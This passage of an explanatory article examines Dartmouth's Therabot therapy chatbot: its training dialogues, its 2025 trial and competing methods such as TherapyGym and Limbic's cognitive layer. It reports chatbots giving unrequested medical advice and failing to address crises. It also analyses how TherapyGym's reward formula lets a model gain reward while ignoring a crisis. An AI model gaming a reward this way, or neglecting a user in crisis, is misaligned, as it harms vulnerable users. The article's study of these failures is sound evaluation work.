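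A prewritten message cannot go wrong in a new way when a user is most vulnerable. Jacobson's approach gives up that advantage for a conversation the user may be more willing to continue. This approach was easier to defend in a trial, where staff read every message and were ready to telephone, than it would be in a product with a million users. Jacobson says future trials will keep human oversight but rely more on the detection models.

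### The same dialogues on newer models

For the trial, the team fine-tuned two newer base models, Falcon-7B and Llama 2-70B, on its dialogues. It used quantized low-rank adaptation (QLoRA), which leaves the original weights fixed. Valley News mistakenly reported that the model was trained "from scratch", and may have done so because it was contrasting Therabot with apps that rent access to a company's model. Dartmouth runs its own model on servers the university controls, but it can do that with an adapted open model as well as one trained from scratch.

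Jacobson told CrisisTalk that the team keeps switching to better base models as they appear. He said Therabot's behavior stays much more similar than one might expect because the training data stay the same, and that the models' "intellectual capacity" changes most. This similarity is to be expected for messages like those in the dialogues, because fine-tuning pushes every base model toward the same replies. For unfamiliar messages, the replies depend more on each base model's original training. One model may be more likely than another to go along with a request for a strict diet, so the team would have to repeat its safety tests after every change.

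Jacobson gave no measurements of how similar the versions are. The 9-in-10 figure doesn't show this either, because the team obtained it in 2022, before Falcon or Llama 2 existed. It describes an earlier and weaker model than the ones trial participants used.

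## What the evidence says about the training-data lesson

The team's trial is good evidence that Therabot helps people, but there is weaker evidence that its expert-written training dialogues are the reason. Even if they are, recent work with general models casts some doubt on whether every developer needs to write such dialogues to get similar results.

### The trial

For *Randomized Trial of a Generative AI Chatbot for Mental Health Treatment* (2025), Heinz, Mackin, Trudeau and colleagues used advertisements on Meta's platforms to recruit 210 American adults with major depression, generalized anxiety disorder or a high risk of an eating disorder. The researchers randomly assigned 106 to Therabot and 104 to a waitlist. The app prompted its users every day for four weeks, and they could keep using it without prompts for another four. Both groups filled in symptom questionnaires after four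 and eight weeks.

| Condition | Average fall in Therabot users' symptoms | Effect size against the waitlist |
|---|---|---|
| Depression | 51% | 0.85 to 0.90 |
| Generalized anxiety | 31% | 0.79 to 0.84 |
| Risk of an eating disorder | 19% | 0.63 to 0.82 |

The effect size measures the gap between the groups in standard deviations, and researchers conventionally call 0.8 large. The percentages are less informative because people on the waitlist improved too. After eight weeks, the average score on a 27-point depression questionnaire had fallen by 7.9 points among Therabot users and by 4.2 among those waiting. That leaves about 3.7 points that can be credited to Therabot, a little under half of the 51% improvement.

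Participants opened Therabot on 24 days on average, and Dartmouth reported that use rose at difficult times such as the middle of the night. Participants rated their bond with it at 3.59 out of 5, similar to what outpatients report about human therapists. Heinz told Valley News (2026) that some users seemed disappointed when the trial ended, and that the team now ends each study with a formal hand-off.

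### When staff stepped in

Staff read every message and intervened 15 times over safety concerns such as suicidal thoughts, and 13 times to correct an inappropriate reply from Therabot. Some of those replies gave medical advice, which the team had not foreseen.

The roughly 101 people who used Therabot sent about 26,000 messages in all. If each message got one reply, staff corrected about 1 reply in 2,000. In 2022, the team's raters had found about 1 in 10 unacceptable. The trial version may have been much better than the 2022 version, but staff probably also let vague or clumsy replies pass, so the low number of corrections does not mean nearly all the replies were good therapy.

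Therabot's medical advice may be due to a gap in the training dialogues, like the gap involving requests for help losing weight. If the dialogues seldom showed Therabot declining a medical question, fine-tuning would have done little to stop the model from answering one.

### Better than what?

The psychologist Linda Michaels, who chairs the Psychotherapy Action Network, objected to the trial in a letter that MindSite News published as *Therabot Study Flawed and Biased*. She pointed out that Therabot's developer had run the study, that it was short, and that the control group did nothing. She wrote that talking about one's problems usually helps, even if the listener is a friend or a pet. She also thought the trial measured too little, since people want therapy to improve their relationships and self-understanding as well as their symptoms.

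Jacobson responds to criticism of the waitlist by saying that the first question was whether Therabot beats no treatment. That is a reasonable place to start, since many people get none. But a waitlist is an easy comparison to beat, because people on it know they are waiting, people with the app may expect to feel better, and both groups report their own symptoms.

A chatbot can show a smaller advantage when it is compared with another treatment instead of a waitlist. Limbic, a British company, tested its own generative app for CBT against digital workbooks over six weeks. Limbic's *AI-enabled conversational agent increases engagement with cognitive-behavioral therapy* reports that the app was as effective as the workbooks. That is a good result for patients who dislike workbooks, but it suggests that part of a chatbot's advantage over a waitlist may come from having any structured exercises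 at all.

The trial offers even less support for comparisons with human therapists. MPR News' *The (artificial intelligence) therapist can see you now* began by reporting that well-trained bots can match or outdo human clinicians, though the trial included none. Jacobson compared Therabot's results with those of the best psychotherapy trials, which enrolled different patients and often used different control groups. *When can AI psychotherapy be considered comparable to human psychotherapy* adds that most chatbot studies cover mild to moderate depression and anxiety, and often exclude severe or high-risk cases. It argues that developers should either show benefits across a wider range of patients or present their chatbots as tools for limited problems.

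The team has said it wants to compare Therabot with therapists, but it does not appear to have published results from such a comparison. The one later trial with public details is much smaller. It tests Therabot-CALM, which the Center for Technology and Behavioral Health describes as a version for people who have cannabis use disorder along with depression or anxiety. Fifteen participants help adapt the app in interviews and then use it for four weeks. The registration, reproduced in FindATrial's *Using a chatbot to help with anxiety and depression*, lists a single group, so the trial cannot show whether the chatbot caused any improvement. The pilot is meant to prepare for a full randomized trial.

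### Did the dialogues cause the benefit?

Participants in the 2025 trial got a model trained on good dialogues, along with daily reminders, help at any hour, and a research team that would call if something went wrong. The control group got none of these, so the trial cannot separate the effect of the dialogues from the effects of the rest.

Jacobson told CrisisTalk that he suspects Therabot helped partly because of the bond people formed with it. If he is right, the dialogues helped partly by making Therabot seem trustworthy. But people also grow attached to companion chatbots that have no clinical training, so a bond is weak evidence that any particular kind of training data helped.

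The rise in the team's own ratings, from 1 acceptable reply in 10 to 9 in 10, is more direct evidence. But the team does not appear to have published its rating method, and Jacobson has not said whether both models started from the same base model. Freely available base models improved quickly in those years. GPT-J, released in 2021, had 6 billion weights, about 17 times as many as the GPT-2 model that Wang and colleagues had fine-tuned on therapy transcripts. If the team switched to a better base model when it changed the data, some of the improvement came from the base model.

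In Jacobson's favor, the 9-in-10 model was small by today's standards and came before ChatGPT, so the much stronger models of later years cannot explain the improvement. A better base model alone would not have stopped the "Mm-hmm" replies either, because a more capable model trained on the same transcripts would have predicted them at least as accurately.

It is harder to tell which property of the dialogues mattered. Unlike the therapy transcripts, they were written, answered the patient directly, followed a manual and had passed a review. Any of these differences could account for much of the rise. Sensible people writing helpful replies without a treatment manual might also have reached 9 in 10. That would still support Jacobson's view that the early data were wrong, but it would make the manuals, and much of the clinical expertise, less important than he believes.

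The team could settle this with an experiment. They could fine-tune copies of one base model separately on the forum conversations, the transcripts and the dialogues, and give another copy only a good prompt. Outside clinicians could then rate the replies without knowing which version wrote them. This would take little work compared with the project's 100,000 hours.

To find out whether patients benefit from the dialogues, researchers would need a trial that changes only the model. The makers of Woebot, another CBT chatbot, have run a trial of this type. As *Safety and User Experience of a Generative Artificial Intelligence Digital Mental Health Intervention* describes, they gave 81 people a version with generative AI and 79 people a rule-based version of the same product for two weeks, so that generative AI was the only intended difference. A similar trial of Therabot would have to be larger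 than the first one. To have an 80% chance of detecting an effect of size d, a simple two-group trial needs about

n ≈ 16 / d²

people in each group. An effect of 0.8 requires 25 per group. If expert-written dialogues were better than a good prompt by 0.2, which would still matter across thousands of patients, the trial would need 400 per group.

### A general chatbot as the comparison

Jacobson ranks fine-tuning on expert data above prompting, and considers document retrieval similar in style to prompting. But his tests of general models predate the trial, and those models have improved greatly since.

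*Effectiveness of a Fully Automated Mobile Therapeutic Versus a General Chatbot* (Kuta, Novak and colleagues, 2026) compared a therapy app called ChatMind with ordinary ChatGPT, which then ran mainly on GPT-4o. ChatMind offers solution-focused therapy, in which the patient names a goal and looks for a small step toward it. The study randomly assigned English-speaking adults who were not in psychiatric treatment to three groups, and the analysis included 147 of them. One group was asked to complete nine ChatMind sessions in three weeks, another to have nine conversations with ChatGPT about whatever was bothering them, and the third did neither.

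Depression scores fell by 2.7 points more with ChatMind than in the untreated group, and by 2.5 points more with ChatGPT. On anxiety and well-being, neither chatbot did significantly better than no treatment. ChatMind reduced depression scores by 0.19 points more than ChatGPT, but the 95% confidence interval ran from 2.6 points in ChatMind's favor to 2.2 points in ChatGPT's, which is too wide to show that they are equally good. Kuta and colleagues had chosen their sample size to detect an effect of 1.24, which is larger than any that Therabot achieved against a waitlist. Many participants also dropped out, and only 39% of the ChatMind group completed all their sessions, compared with 62% of the ChatGPT group.

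The paper describes ChatMind as "trained" to deliver therapy, but according to its methods section, ChatMind was adapted through prompts and a specialized architecture. So the study did not test Jacobson's preferred method. If anything, the result fits his low opinion of prompting, since the structured prompts brought no detectable gain.

The ChatGPT group's results are more awkward for Jacobson. These participants used a chatbot that nobody had adapted for therapy, yet their depression scores improved 2.5 points more than those of the untreated group. After four weeks in the Therabot trial, the corresponding gap between users and the waitlist was 3.5 points. The difference between the two gaps doesn't measure what the dialogues added, because Therabot's users had diagnosed conditions and more room to improve. But a fair part of Therabot's benefit may be available from any competent chatbot.

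### Scoring conversations instead of writing them

Expert-written dialogues are also no longer the only way to train a model on what clinicians consider good therapy. Huang, Chbeir and colleagues (2026), in *TherapyGym*, let a small model practice on simulated patients and rewarded it for good conversations. They started with Qwen3-4B, an open model with about 4 billion weights. A second model played the patient, using one of about 13,000 profiles. A third, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, read each finished conversation and scored it on the Cognitive Therapy Rating Scale, which supervisors use to judge human CBT therapists. Each skill gets between 0 and 6 points. The reward for a conversation was

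R = Σ (skill score / 6) − 0.1 × (number of types of safety failure)

where the sum runs over nine skills, such as setting an agenda and giving homework. The four types of safety failure included giving medical advice and failing to address a crisis. For each patient, the model produced four conversations. The training program then made the model's words in the better-scoring conversations more probable and those in the worse ones less probable. Unlike ordinary fine-tuning, this method needs no recorded replies.

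Two clinicians then rated 20 conversations from before training and 20 from after it, without knowing which were which.

| Clinicians' rating | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Average CBT skill, from 0 to 1 | 0.15 | 0.57 |
| Interpersonal effectiveness | 0.38 | 0.67 |
| Setting an agenda | 0.04 | 0.48 |
| Failed to address a crisis | 50% | 20% |
| Failed to address abuse | 20% | 20% |
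| Failed to address trouble functioning in daily life | 80% | 40% |

The "before" column supports a warning Jacobson gave Dartmouth, that it is easy to produce a demonstration that "looks great at first glance" without establishing that it is safe. The untrained model scored best on interpersonal effectiveness, roughly how warm and genuine it seemed, but it failed to address a crisis in half the conversations. A user who judged the model by its warmth could easily have missed those failures.

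Training reduced the danger but didn't eliminate it, possibly in part because of the reward formula. Raising the score for one skill by one point adds 1/6, or about 0.17, to the reward, while a safety failure subtracts only 0.1. A model could therefore increase its reward by setting a slightly better agenda, even if it ignored a crisis. Still, when Huang and colleagues removed the penalty, the average rate of safety failures after training, as scored by the AI judge, was 43% instead of 13%.

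Two further results bear on whether developers need data like the Dartmouth team's. Huang and colleagues found that training on scores produced more CBT skill than their versions of fine-tuning and automatic prompt improvement, but they did not have the Dartmouth dialogues to train on, so this does not count against Jacobson's method. The second result is harder to reconcile with his ranking. The AI judge scored the trained model 0.59 for skill, below OpenAI's o3-mini (0.65) and Meta's Llama 4 Scout (0.61), which had only been given instructions in a prompt. Prompting may work much better with a strong model than it did when Jacobson formed his view.

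All of these conversations were with simulated patients, who, like a writer's invented patients, may be easier to treat than real ones. The AI judge also agreed only moderately with clinicians, with a correlation of 0.56. Experts still had to check the judge, which took 993 ratings of 116 conversations. But rating a conversation is much quicker than writing one, so this approach could need far less clinical labor than Therabot did.

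### Adding to a general model without retraining it

Limbic instead added a separate layer of clinical reasoning to general language models, as described in *A Cognitive Layer Architecture to Support Large-Language Model Performance in Psychotherapy Interactions* (Rollwage, Juchems and colleagues, 2026). According to Emora Health, a therapy provider, 227 adults with symptoms of depression or anxiety took part in the trial. Each had one CBT session by text with a plain language model, the same model with the added layer, or one of six licensed human therapists.

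The model with the layer scored higher for CBT skill than the human therapists did, and Limbic puts the model's advantage over general models at 43%. Two of the groups used the same model, so the trial isolates the effect of the layer, whereas the Therabot trial could not isolate the effect of the dialogues. The results suggest that general models lack some therapeutic skill, as Jacobson believes, but that developers can supply it without fine-tuning on thousands of invented conversations.

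A single session is weak evidence of whether patients recover, and typing may have put the human therapists at a disadvantage. Therapist Brief, a newsletter for clinicians, notes that the leading researchers work for Limbic. It also reports that, across 19,674 transcripts from real users, people whose transcripts showed more activity from the layer tended to improve more. The layer may have helped them, or people who were already recovering may have talked in ways that activated it.

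General models still seem weakest at the parts of therapy that treatment manuals describe most specifically. *Study finds AI chatbots can conduct basic therapy sessions* (Dolan, 2026) reports on research in which a language model managed basic therapeutic conversations but struggled to apply particular techniques consistently. Dialogues written from manuals might help most with this, provided they also show what to do when a technique doesn't suit the patient.

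### Real therapy as training data

Jacobson's second failure does not prove that recorded therapy is useless for training. His team used it as the main example of how to reply, and their base model was much weaker than current ones. A developer could instead train a model on such material early, to expose it to what patients talk about, and then train it to answer in a chat window.

Slingshot AI describes a similar approach for its chatbot Ash. It first trained a model on a very large collection of "behavioral health data" covering many styles of therapy, and its clinical team then fine-tuned the model for conversations with an AI. Slingshot doesn't specify how much of the collection consists of therapy sessions, so Ash is at best a partial test of the lesson. The Hemingway Report's *Reflections on Slingshot's Real World Study*, by a consultant to the company, also points out that the study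 behind Ash's published results followed a single group of users and so cannot show that Ash caused any change in them.

Developers can also choose which recordings to train on. Huang and colleagues ran their AI judge on transcripts of 133 clinician-led counseling sessions that other people had already labeled as high or low quality. The high-quality sessions averaged 0.41 for CBT skill and the low-quality ones 0.13. A developer could use such scores to discard poor sessions before training. Even the best transcripts would leave out the therapist's nods, so someone would have to rewrite the spoken replies to make sense in a chat.
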